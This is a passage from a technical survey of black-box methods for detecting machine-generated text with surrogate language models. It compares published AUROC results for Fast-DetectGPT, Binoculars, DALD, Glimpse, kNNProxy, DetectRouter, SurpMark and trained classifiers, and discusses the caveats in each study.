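Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that a large model resembling the suspected source was a poor surrogate, though it would seem the natural choice. They used 23 models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to detect text from 15 generators. They scored the text with DetectGPT's formula but did not divide by the standard deviation. Their test texts were Wikipedia passages and short stories.

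The best fully trained surrogate was Meta's OPT-125M, with an average AUROC of 0.92. On average, it came within 0.07 of the generators' scores on their own text. OPT-6.7B, which is more than fifty times larger, averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Training longer also made surrogates worse. Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved at various points in training, and the final copy was consistently the worst detector. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model that had completed between 3% and 35% of its training came within 0.05 of the generators' scores on their own text.

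Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by comparing how each surrogate scores human and machine text. Large models fit human writing better, so they assign it a higher likelihood, which narrows the gap between human and machine text. They also give relatively low probabilities to text from smaller generators. Small models fit human writing poorly but still give high probabilities to text from generators of their own size or larger. In the terms used earlier for log-likelihood, shrinking the surrogate increases its divergence from human writing more than its divergence from the source.

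For the same reason, the averages apply less well to frontier models. Most of the 15 generators were small, and large surrogates did worst on small generators, so the average of 0.46 exaggerates the problem for someone auditing a large model. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M scored 0.81 and OPT-6.7B scored 0.58. The small model still had a substantial advantage, but 0.81 is well below 0.92.

Mitchell and colleagues had seen hints of the same pattern with three models. Each was best at detecting its own text, but GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo were better surrogates than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The effect was much weaker in Bao and colleagues' tests on GPT-3 text, where Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.875 with GPT-2 as the scoring model, 0.870 with GPT-Neo and 0.852 with GPT-J.

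### Nine models scoring one another

Sun and colleagues tested mismatch more systematically. They had nine open models each write 500 continuations of BBC news articles from the first 30 tokens, then used every model as the surrogate for all nine sets. The Fast-DetectGPT averages given earlier, 0.94 for matched pairs and 0.71 for mismatched ones, come from this test. The next table summarizes the results by surrogate, with averages calculated from their matrix.

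| Surrogate | Parameters (billions) | AUROC on its own text | Average on the other eight | Range on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.47–0.78 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.87 |
| OPT | 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50–0.95 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.54–0.95 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.58–0.84 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.59–0.84 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.49–0.92 |
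| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.94 |
| gpt-oss | 20 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64–0.93 |

No surrogate is reliable in every case, and size doesn't predict which will do better. The smallest model has the lowest average, but it is still twelve times the size of OPT-125M, so the test provides little evidence about very small surrogates.

Shared ancestry doesn't predict success either. GPT-Neo and GPT-J come from the same developer and were trained on the same data, but they detect each other's text with AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.61. Both figures are below average in Sun and colleagues' matrix, although the paper says the two models detect each other well. OPT and DeepSeek have no such connection, yet OPT detects DeepSeek's text with an AUROC of 0.95. DeepSeek detects OPT's text with an AUROC of only 0.62.

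The low scores among related models are hard to reconcile with earlier results. Bao and colleagues ran a very similar test, with the same news dataset, prompt length and sampling method. They used GPT-Neo for the log probabilities and GPT-J for the alternative tokens, and got AUROCs of 0.995 on GPT-2 text, 0.986 on OPT text and 0.978 on GPT-NeoX text. Sun and colleagues, using GPT-Neo alone, report 0.68, 0.86 and 0.57 for the same three models. In Bao and colleagues' other tests, using GPT-J for both roles changed average AUROC by no more than 0.02, so the pairing seems unlikely to explain such large gaps. The average of 0.71 may therefore overstate how much mismatch hurts detection, at least for related models.

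However, there is independent evidence that detection can be much worse with a surrogate. When Bao and colleagues applied the same fixed pair to news text from Llama 2, AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when they used Llama 2's own weights. They suspect that the two models' training data overlapped too little.

### Two exceptions to the matching rule

In the matrix, gpt-oss-20b is the one striking exception to the rule that a model detects its own text best. Five other surrogates, including the small Qwen model, detected its text better than it did. Sun and colleagues do not explain this, but the model may have written its texts under different conditions from those in which it scored them. OpenAI trained it to converse in a special format, and a model's probabilities can change a lot when that format is missing, so the same weights could behave like two different models. This explanation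 is hard to check because the paper's description of the experiment lists LLaMA3-8B where the matrix has gpt-oss-20b. Without gpt-oss-20b, the average for matched pairs is 0.975.

The entropy score is the other exception. It averages −μⱼ, which measures how spread out the surrogate's predictions are, and ignores which token came next. Mitchell and colleagues count high entropy as evidence that a machine wrote the text, because that was the more common pattern in their data. In Sun and colleagues' test, the score's average AUROC was 0.55 for matched pairs and 0.71 for mismatched pairs, where it did as well as Fast-DetectGPT.

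This does not show that mismatch helps, because plain likelihood fell from 0.81 to 0.42. Both changes probably have the same cause. Text from an unfamiliar model tends to make the surrogate's predictions less certain and the actual tokens less probable. The lower probability pushes a likelihood detector toward labeling the text human, while the greater uncertainty pushes an entropy detector toward labeling it machine-written, which happened to be correct in this experiment.

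The entropy detector fails on some text where the likelihood detector works. Sun and colleagues also ran LLaMA3-8B as a fixed surrogate on MAGE, a large public benchmark. On text from the OPT models, the likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.31 and the entropy detector had 0.76. On text from OpenAI's models, the likelihood detector had 0.89 and the entropy detector had 0.23.

### Proprietary models and the benefit of hindsight

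Sun and colleagues applied Fast-DetectGPT to MIRAGE, a benchmark of text mostly from commercial models. It covers nine model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as Llama and Qwen, which also have open weights. The models wrote some of the texts from scratch and polished or rewrote human drafts for the others. The best surrogates averaged an AUROC of 0.93 and the worst 0.47, with an overall mean of 0.65. Depending on the surrogate, the AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.92 for Claude and from 0.15 to 0.99 for DeepSeek.

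The paper is unclear about how it calculated the 0.93 and 0.47. Its appendix defines them as averages of the highest and lowest AUROC for each source, but the extremes plotted for the nine families average 0.97 and 0.41. A caption could instead mean that one surrogate averaged 0.93 across all the families, which would be much more encouraging for auditors. On either reading, identifying the best surrogate required knowing which texts were machine-written.

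An auditor facing an unknown text lacks that information, so 0.93 is an upper limit that she may not reach. In the nine-model matrix, choosing the best of the eight mismatched surrogates separately for each source gives an average AUROC of 0.89. Using one surrogate for every source gives 0.76 at best, with Qwen, and choosing Qwen also requires knowing the results. With 500 texts on each side, sampling error for a typical pair is about 0.02, so the differences between surrogates are mostly real.

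Running all nine surrogates and flagging a text if any of them flags it would not solve the problem. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate could be as high as 9%. Sun and colleagues instead train a router to choose a surrogate for each text, but training it requires examples from known sources.

Their two other benchmarks give a better idea of what a fixed surrogate can do. After comparing ten candidates, they chose LLaMA3-8B as the most consistently strong. With Fast-DetectGPT, it averaged 0.81 on EvoBench, which covers 29 versions of seven model families, and 0.70 on MAGE. On EvoBench it scored 0.94 for text from LLaMA3 and its variants, but only 0.75 for GPT-4o. Choosing the surrogate in hindsight also raises these figures somewhat, though much less than choosing a separate one for each source would.

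### What the two studies support together

Mireshghallah and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found that a model unrelated to the source can sometimes detect its text very well, but that with a poor choice of surrogate, detection can be little better than guessing. They don't agree on how to choose one. Mireshghallah and colleagues found an advantage for small models, but they used a perturbation score and mostly older generators. Sun and colleagues tested neither that score nor models as small as OPT-125M. They recommend the surrogate with the smallest divergence from the source, but measuring that divergence requires probabilities that an outside auditor doesn't have.

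A more practical approach is to test candidate surrogates on known samples. If the auditor suspects a particular model and can prompt it, she can collect its replies, add human texts of the same kind, and keep the surrogate that best separates the two. If the text comes from an unknown model, she can't run this test, and results like 0.70 to 0.81 are more realistic than 0.93.

Neither study reports what share of machine texts a surrogate catches at a low false positive rate, the measure that matters most when a detection could lead to an accusation. As a rough guide, if human and machine scores followed bell curves of equal width, the matched average of 0.94 would correspond to catching about 45% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, and the mismatched average of 0.71 to about 6%.

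## Experiments that fit the surrogate to the hidden model

An auditor who has samples of the source model's writing can train a published surrogate on them, or leave its weights unchanged and correct its probabilities. If a provider's API returns probabilities, she can use a proprietary model as the surrogate instead. Researchers have also tried choosing a different surrogate for each text, and keeping a poorly matched surrogate but relying less on its probabilities.

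### Fine-tuning on the source's replies

*DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trained the open model Llama-2-7B to predict about 5,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. For Claude 3, it sent WildChat prompts to the API and trained on the answers. It trained only a small set of added weights, so this took less than ten minutes on four GPUs. Fast-DetectGPT then uses the fitted model's probabilities. The method needs text-only access to the source model, or no access if enough of its replies are already public.

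Fitting Llama-2-7B raised its AUROC on GPT-4's text from 0.71 to 0.995 for news, from 0.80 to 0.98 for biomedical answers and from 0.93 to 0.998 for stories. About 2,000 replies gave most of the benefit. The gain depended heavily on which model was fitted. On Claude 3's biomedical answers, fitting raised Llama-3-8B from 0.78 to 0.91 but GPT-Neo only from 0.89 to 0.90. These tests used only 150 human and 150 machine texts for each kind of writing. The paper's figures for fitted Llama-2-7B on the same Claude answers also range from 0.94 to 0.99.

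Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that it hardly matters whether auditors collect replies from the exact version they want to detect, although the paper advises them to do so. A surrogate trained only on one GPT-4 version scored at least 0.978 when detecting text from other versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including GPT-4o. It also did almost as well on Claude 3 as a surrogate trained on Claude 3's replies. Fitting seems to make the surrogate more like a chat model in general. This helps auditors detect text from an unknown source, but it also means that successful detection is poor evidence that the surrogate has copied one particular model.

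### Using a proprietary model as the surrogate

Large commercial models may resemble one another more than they resemble a small open model, so one of them might make a better surrogate. However, Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole next-token distribution to compute its mean and variance, and commercial APIs return only the top few probabilities. *Glimpse* estimates the rest. In its simplest version, the probability falls by a constant factor g at each rank k after the last one returned, K:

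p(k) = p(K) · g^(k−K), with g ≈ R / (p(K) + R)

R is the probability left over after the top K tokens. In the earlier "President" example, the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28. The factor g is then 0.28/0.39, or about 0.72, so the fourth token gets 0.079, the fifth 0.057, and so on. The method doesn't identify these tokens, because the mean and variance depend only on the probabilities.

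The detector needs the top-k probabilities, as well as level-4 access to score the suspicious text itself. OpenAI's completions interface supplied both at the time, but it no longer does for GPT-4.

*Glimpse* tested the method on text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average AUROC was 0.906 with the usual open pair, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and rose to 0.954 with GPT-3.5 as the surrogate and 0.955 with GPT-4. Newer open models did worse than the old pair, with Llama-3-8B averaging 0.787 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.746. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting GPT-4 text (0.965 against 0.941) but worse at detecting Gemini text (0.895 against 0.924).

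The prompt mattered more than the choice between these two proprietary surrogates. When GPT-4 scored its own text without a prompt, AUROC was 0.73. With a prompt of a few sentences that cast GPT-4 as a writer finishing an article, AUROC was 0.97. The weights were identical in both cases, which supports the earlier explanation for gpt-oss-20b's poor results on its own text. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from five prompts compared on the test texts.

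Using GPT-3.5 as the surrogate improved detection of untouched text but not of paraphrased text. After a paraphrasing program reworded ChatGPT's writing, GPT-3.5 caught an average of 25% of it at a 1% false positive rate, while the open pair caught 51%. GPT-3.5 caught under 1% of the reworded news articles.

### Retrieving the source's next tokens

kNNProxy, the method of Wong and colleagues, corrects a surrogate's predictions by looking up what a chat model wrote in similar contexts. The auditor first runs the surrogate over a collection of machine-written text. At every position she stores two things: the surrogate's internal representation of the context, which is a list of numbers, and the token that came next. For their main test, Wong and colleagues built this store from GPT-4's replies in WildChat, the same collection that Zeng and colleagues used.

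To score a suspicious text, the auditor runs the surrogate over it and finds the k stored contexts closest to the context at each position. If neighbour j is at distance dⱼ, its weight is

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / [exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−d_k/τ)]

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest neighbours dominate. The retrieved probability of a token v, written n(v), is the total weight of the neighbours that v followed. The method then blends n(v) with the surrogate's own probability, q(v):

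p̂(v) = λ · q(v) + (1 − λ) · n(v)

Suppose the text so far is "The ship left at" and the surrogate gives "dawn" a probability of 0.20. The four nearest stored contexts are at distances 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the tokens that followed them were "noon", "dawn", "dawn" and "night". With τ = 2, the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so the retrieved probability of "dawn" is 0.39. With λ = 0.5, the blended probability is 0.5 · 0.20 + 0.5 · 0.39, or about 0.30. Blending halves the probability of any token that followed none of these contexts.

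The auditor repeats this at every position and gives the blended distributions to Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. She can also use the method to attribute text to a model if she keeps a separate store for each candidate.

Wong and colleagues let λ vary from token to token. It is lower when the neighbours are close and several carry substantial weight, so the retrieved distribution counts for more. In their tests of the settings, the AUROC was 0.810 with the surrogate alone (λ = 1), 0.905 with a fixed λ of 0.1, and 0.911 with the varying λ. At λ = 0.1 the surrogate supplies only a tenth of the final distribution, so it mainly serves to find similar contexts.

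Clipping very low log probabilities then raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943, about a quarter of the total improvement over the surrogate alone. Clipping requires nothing from the source model, so it might also improve unfitted detectors.

A store of GPT-4's writing worked best for every source tested, including Claude. On Claude 3 Sonnet's text, AUROC was 0.966 with the GPT-4 store and 0.916 with a store of Claude's writing. The stores may have differed in size and in the age of the models, but the result agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that a surrogate can improve without fitting the specific source.

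### A comparison on eight proprietary models

Wong and colleagues compared the fitting methods on 900 human texts and 3,600 machine texts from eight proprietary models. They did not refit anything for each source. All the kNNProxy results below use the single GPT-4 store, and the DALD results use Zeng and colleagues' published model. The figures are AUROCs.

| Source | Fast-DetectGPT | + DALD | + kNNProxy | Binoculars | + DALD | + kNNProxy |
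|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.868 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.811 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.689 | 0.989 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.940 | 0.992 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.991 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.773 | 0.988 |
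| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.810 | 0.975 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| Average | 0.893 | 0.923 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.866 | 0.990 |

Unfitted Binoculars (0.974) beats the best fitted version of Fast-DetectGPT (0.954). Part of that lead may come from the surrogates, because only Binoculars uses the Falcon pair when unfitted. But the kNNProxy versions of both detectors use the Falcon pair, and Binoculars still leads by 0.990 to 0.954. An auditor using Fast-DetectGPT would therefore gain more by switching to Binoculars than by fitting the surrogate. Fitting Binoculars afterward would add a smaller improvement.

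Near the top of the scale, small differences in AUROC correspond to large differences in detection rate. If scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.893 would catch about 28% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 52% at 0.954, 66% at 0.974 and 83% at 0.990.

Binoculars' score falls from 0.974 to 0.866 when it uses DALD, but this version also replaces the Falcon pair with Llama-2-7B and its fitted copy. Wong and colleagues give no score for Binoculars with an unfitted Llama pair, so the drop does not show that fine-tuning itself was harmful. Binoculars needs two models that differ in a useful way, and Llama-2-7B and its fitted copy may not differ in that way.

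The base model also affects the comparison between kNNProxy and DALD. In a separate test on five of the eight sources, kNNProxy averaged 0.953 with Falcon-7B-Instruct but 0.924 with Llama-2-7B, the model that DALD uses. DALD averaged 0.939 with Fast-DetectGPT on the same five sources. kNNProxy's advantage may therefore come largely from Falcon.

In Wong and colleagues' test, DALD scored 0.899 on GPT-4 and 0.811 on GPT-4 Turbo, which is also far below what Zeng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 versions. This may be because the two tests combined the data differently. Zeng and colleagues scored each kind of writing separately. Wong and colleagues describe their figures as averages over three kinds, but their unfitted results for the five older sources match those that *Glimpse* gives for the three kinds pooled, so their figures may be pooled too. Pooling penalises a detector that scores stories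 higher than biomedical answers, even if it separates human from machine text well within each kind.

All eight source models are now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the newest date from early 2025. Wong and colleagues mention GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 in their introduction as examples of recent models, but tested none of them. The 0.990 figure is therefore weak evidence about the GPT-6 generation, though it is strong evidence about the models tested.

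### Choosing a surrogate for each text

Sun and colleagues trained DetectRouter, a router that converts a text into a point in an abstract space. Each of ten open surrogates has ten reference points in that space, and the surrogate with the reference point nearest to the text's point scores the text.

Sun and colleagues trained the router in two stages. They first generated 30,000 texts with open models and trained the router to place each text near the reference points of the model that wrote it. They then used all ten surrogates to score text from the commercial models in MIRAGE, and adjusted the router so that surrogates giving a text higher detection scores ended up closer to it. The detection scores stand in for the unknown divergence between source and surrogate.

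With Fast-DetectGPT, the router improved on the average AUROCs of LLaMA3-8B alone, from 0.810 to 0.908 on EvoBench and from 0.697 to 0.779 on MAGE. The gains were very uneven:

| Benchmark and source family | Fixed surrogate | Router |
|---|---|---|
| EvoBench: GPT-4o | 0.749 | 0.943 |
| EvoBench: Claude | 0.816 | 0.942 |
| EvoBench: LLaMA2 | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| MAGE: OpenAI | 0.764 | 0.932 |
| MAGE: OPT | 0.646 | 0.676 |
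| MAGE: EleutherAI | 0.581 | 0.598 |

The router's large gains were on commercial chat models, which also produced most of the second-stage training texts. If the router worked by matching texts to similar surrogates, detection should have improved the most on OPT and EleutherAI text, because its pool includes an OPT model and three EleutherAI models, all of which detected their own text almost perfectly in the nine-model test.

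The entropy results suggest another explanation, which is that the router may be sending human and machine texts to different surrogates whose scores run at different levels. The choice of surrogate would then separate the texts by itself, much as a trained classifier does. On EvoBench, the entropy score's average AUROC rose from 0.375 with one fixed surrogate to 0.897 with the router. Its routed results for each of the seven model families were within about two points of those for routed Fast-DetectGPT. Such close agreement between two very different formulas would be surprising if the results depended mainly on the formula. The agreement is weaker on MAGE, so this explanation is only a possibility.

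Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the second-stage data, using each surrogate's internal representations. The best classifier's AUROC was well below the router's on EvoBench (0.793 against 0.908) but almost equal to it on MAGE (0.776 against 0.779). On MAGE, routing therefore added little to what a classifier could learn from the training texts.

### Comparing patterns of surprise

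SurpMark keeps a mismatched surrogate but relies less on the exact size of its probabilities. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) convert each token's negative log probability into one of about six or seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising. They then count how often one level follows another. In their data, machine text was more likely than human text to return to predictable words right after a surprising one.

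The auditor makes the same counts for a set of human texts and a set of machine texts. SurpMark measures how far the suspicious text's pattern is from each reference and subtracts one distance from the other. Chen and Khisti prove that the result is equivalent to a log-likelihood ratio if each level depends only on the one before it. The result therefore includes a very coarse version of the human-text probability that simpler detectors leave out.

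Take an invented case with only two levels. In human text, another surprising word follows a surprising one 40% of the time, and in machine text 20% of the time. Suppose a suspicious text has 30 surprising words, and another surprising word follows 7 of them. The evidence from those 30 steps is

7 · log(0.2/0.4) + 23 · log(0.8/0.6) = −4.85 + 6.62 = 1.77

so this pattern is about six times as likely from the machine as from a person. If a different surrogate made every word seem a little less likely, the levels would shift for the references and the suspicious text alike, and the comparison could still work.

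Chen and Khisti tested detectors on text from GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 300 human and 300 machine reference texts for each kind of writing and GPT-2 Large as the default surrogate. On GPT-5-Chat, the newest source model in any of these experiments, SurpMark had an AUROC of 0.813. Fast-DetectGPT had 0.434 and Binoculars 0.497, both slightly worse than guessing. Averaged over the three proprietary models, SurpMark had 0.783 and Binoculars 0.651.

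The older detectors might have done better with stronger surrogates. Chen and Khisti found that most of them improved with a stronger surrogate, especially on GPT-5-Chat's stories, while SurpMark changed little. Binoculars scored 0.745 on Gemini 1.5 Flash in their test, compared with 0.920 on Gemini 1.5 Pro in Wong and colleagues' test with the Falcon pair. SurpMark also had examples of the source's writing to compare against, which the other two lacked. Even so, the sharp drop in scores on GPT-5-Chat suggests that the AUROCs above 0.95 on older models may not carry over to newer ones.

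Chen and Khisti note that SurpMark could produce more false positives on human texts that its surrogate saw during training. The surrogate's predictions for those texts may be unusually smooth, which makes the texts look more machine-written.

### Unfamiliar domains

An auditor's samples will often be a different kind of writing from the suspicious text. DALD performed well under this condition in Zeng and colleagues' own tests. After training on general chat, it had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.9998 on six genres from RAID, a public detection benchmark, compared with 0.855 to 0.913 for the unfitted detector. On code written by GPT-4, fitting raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.908.

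The main risk with Glimpse is that a threshold chosen for one domain won't suit another. *Glimpse* set the threshold on two kinds of writing and applied it to the third. On GPT-4's text, accuracy was 90% with GPT-4 as the surrogate and 78% with the open pair. For biomedical answers alone, it was 85% and 66%.

Wong and colleagues tested kNNProxy on DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and deliberately altered texts. When they built the store from the benchmark's own training texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.999. For stores built from a different topic, they instead reported F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught. F1 averaged 0.909, compared with 0.774 for unfitted Binoculars. Because the measures differ, readers can't tell how much accuracy fell on the unfamiliar topic. The F1 comparison also depends on thresholds,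 and kNNProxy used one threshold throughout. If Wong and colleagues used the test scores to choose it, the comparison would favour their method.

They also built a version with several stores and a router that picks one by topic. When no store covered the text's topic, F1 was 0.911, almost the same as with a single store. Stores built from a different model did about as well on average (0.906), but on Claude Instant's text F1 was only 0.68 to 0.76.

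SurpMark was less accurate on the same benchmark, but changing the domain of its references made little difference. With references from the same domain, AUROC was 0.902 on Yelp reviews, 0.813 on stories and 0.867 on scientific abstracts. References from another domain lowered these scores by at most about 0.05, and in one case raised the score slightly. At a 5% false positive rate, SurpMark caught between 50% and 67% of machine-generated texts in these tests.

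Sun and colleagues do not report DetectRouter's results by domain. Its training data and both test benchmarks include news and academic writing, and MIRAGE and EvoBench draw some of their news from the same collection of BBC articles. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the router would handle a new kind of text.

The next table lists each method's requirements and results. The results are average AUROCs except where the table names a single source.

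| Method | Access needed | Upkeep when the source changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALD | Text-only access, or an existing collection of the source's replies | Collect a few thousand new replies and fine-tune again, if the old fit no longer works | Eight models: Fast-DetectGPT 0.893 to 0.923; Binoculars 0.974 to 0.866 |
| Glimpse | Probabilities for submitted text, from the source or another proprietary model | No training, but the auditor must recheck prompts and thresholds, and loses the method if the provider withdraws the probabilities | Eight models, with OpenAI's davinci-002 as surrogate: Fast-DetectGPT 0.893 to 0.930 |
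| kNNProxy | Text-only access, or an existing collection of machine-written text | Add new replies to the store; no training | Eight models: Fast-DetectGPT 0.893 to 0.954; Binoculars 0.974 to 0.990 |
| DetectRouter | None to the source of the text, but training needs examples from many known models | Score new examples with all ten surrogates and retrain the router | Fast-DetectGPT on EvoBench 0.810 to 0.908; on MAGE 0.697 to 0.779 |
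| SurpMark | Text-only access or existing machine texts, plus human texts | Collect 100 to 300 new reference texts and recount the patterns | GPT-5-Chat: 0.813, against 0.434 for Fast-DetectGPT |

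## Surrogate scores against trained classifiers and frontier models as judges

An auditor with enough of a model's writing to fit a surrogate could use the same samples to train a classifier. A classifier learns from labelled examples to tell machine text from human text and doesn't need to compute likelihoods. The auditor could also ask a frontier model who wrote the suspicious text. In recent tests, both approaches detected machine text far better than off-the-shelf surrogates did.

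### What training examples add

Ko and colleagues tested surrogate scores and trained classifiers on MAABench, the benchmark they built for their attribution work. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one open model each from Mistral and Meta wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews from identical prompts. Both these replies and the human texts used for comparison are about 90 to 220 words long. The classifiers were trained on about 150,000 of the replies and 30,000 human texts, while the surrogate scores used none of this training data.

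The table gives AUROCs, followed by the share of machine texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. In the third column, later model versions such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 wrote the machine texts. In the fourth, the same versions wrote patent abstracts and forum questions under a different system prompt.

| Detector | Models and genres as in training | Later versions | Later versions, new genres |
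|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 (17%) | 0.58 (13%) | 0.51 (13%) |
| Binoculars | 0.71 (26%) | 0.63 (20%) | 0.58 (12%) |
| ReMoDetect | 0.77 (18%) | 0.73 (15%) | 0.80 (30%) |
| OTBDetector (trained) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (99.6%) | 0.97 (94%) |
| DA-MTL (trained) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (98%) |
| ATLAS (trained) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (99.9%) | 1.00 (97%) |

ReMoDetect uses the score of a reward model, which rates how good a reply is. This works to some extent because developers train chat models to earn high ratings. ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' own method, uses a fitted surrogate for each model family.

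Even in the table's easiest column, Binoculars would have to flag 91% of the human texts to catch 95% of the machine texts. The trained detectors differ mainly in having labelled examples, so they can use anything that distinguishes human from machine texts. A weak underlying model doesn't explain the result, because all three trained detectors start from Qwen2.5-7B or its chat-trained version, the same two models that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars took their probabilities from.

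Some of those differences may have little to do with authorship. For example, only 5% of Claude's replies were shorter than 180 words, while 5% of the human texts were shorter than 96. Length can't explain everything, because Mistral's replies averaged 162 words and the human texts 167. Quirks of the training corpora can't explain everything either, since the detectors still worked on patents and forum questions. But Ko and colleagues produced all the machine texts with similar instructions, which a student or a spammer would not follow.

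### Why Binoculars scores 0.97 in one test and 0.71 in another

Unfitted Binoculars averaged 0.974 in Wong and colleagues' test on eight proprietary models. MAABench differs from that test in several ways, and the evidence on how much each difference matters is uneven.

The proprietary generators in MAABench are newer than Wong and colleagues' sources, which date from early 2025 or before. Its oldest GPT and Claude models are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its oldest Mistral and Llama models are no newer than Wong and colleagues' sources, so age can explain only part of the difference. When Ko and colleagues switched to newer model versions within MAABench but kept the prompts and human texts the same, Binoculars fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

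Wong and colleagues also used a different surrogate pair (Falcon) from Ko and colleagues (Qwen). In the *Glimpse* tests, Fast-DetectGPT did much worse with Qwen2.5-7B than with an older pair of models. If Binoculars is similarly sensitive, the choice of surrogate could account for much of the drop.

Short texts make detection harder, but length is unlikely to be the main cause. If scores follow bell curves and tokens are independent, the separation between human and machine texts grows with the square root of their length. Raising an AUROC from 0.71 to 0.97 would then take texts about twelve times as long, roughly 2,000 words. The biomedical answers in Wong and colleagues' test were surely much shorter.

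Ko and colleagues gave the models only a title or a few similar details, and told them to invent every name, date and figure. Invented details are hard for any surrogate to predict, although Binoculars corrects for some of this. The sampling temperature of 0.7 should have made detection easier, because it favours likely tokens.

The human texts may also be unusually hard to classify. They include Wikipedia entries and abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and Qwen's developers may well have trained on both. Binoculars tends to misclassify memorized text as machine-generated, as it did with the US Constitution. Ko and colleagues don't report detection results by genre, so it's impossible to tell how much this contributed.

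An auditor therefore can't assume a published score for Binoculars will hold for her own texts. She would need to test Binoculars on recent samples of the same genre and length, which she could also use to train a classifier.

### Detection after rewriting

People who want to hide their use of a model rarely submit its first draft. *Beyond Global Scalars* introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark of 16,000 human passages, each paired with a rewrite by one of six frontier models. There are 36 kinds of rewriting instructions, from light polishing to deliberate disguise.

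The paper's own detector, NeuroStat, uses the surrogate Qwen2-0.5B in two ways. One branch takes the text's whole sequence of token log probabilities, which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars reduce to one number, and passes it through a small neural network that responds to sudden local changes. The surrogate's average uncertainty about the text determines how much those changes count. A second branch summarizes the surrogate's internal representations of the text, which carry information about style and content, and a final classifier combines the two branches. The training data in *Beyond Global Scalars* consisted of only 500 human texts and their polished versions, and included none of MOSAIC's 36 kinds of rewriting.

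NeuroStat had an AUROC of 0.996 on the plainly generated texts in MIRAGE, the benchmark of mostly commercial models that Sun and colleagues also used. On MOSAIC, its AUROC was 0.834, and it caught 58% of the rewritten texts at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-5.4 was the hardest of the six models to detect, with an AUROC of 0.796, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.813. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 across the eight broad categories of rewriting, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any one category. Fast-DetectGPT (0.46) and Binoculars (0.49) were slightly worse than guessing.

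The paper also tested each branch by itself on MOSAIC:

| Version of NeuroStat | Average AUROC on MOSAIC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities only | 0.746 |
| Internal representations only | 0.749 |
| Both, simply joined | 0.788 |
| Both, with uncertainty weighting | 0.834 |

The surrogate's probabilities evidently contain useful information that the one-number formulas discard, and adding them to a classifier improves it. This is the best evidence in these tests that surrogate likelihoods are still useful for detection, as one input to a trained detector. They matter less when nobody has disguised the text. A classifier without the probability branch already reached 0.979 on MIRAGE's plainly generated texts.

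The 0.834 figure is hard to apply to text that a model wrote from scratch. Every machine text in MOSAIC began as a human one, so a person supplied the content and often some of the wording, and even a lightly polished passage counts as machine-written. MOSAIC tests only indirectly whether a detector can catch an essay that someone generated with a model and then disguised.

### Pangram, a commercial classifier

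Pangram Labs sells one of the most widely used classifiers. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, introduced it as a neural network trained to separate human from machine text, and reported far lower error rates than DetectGPT and competing products. The company trains it on human texts and machine versions of them, and repeatedly adds examples near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, describe a later version that keeps the same basic design and can also classify mixed human and machine writing. Pangram doesn't estimate how likely the source model was to write the text, so it isn't a surrogate method in the sense used here.

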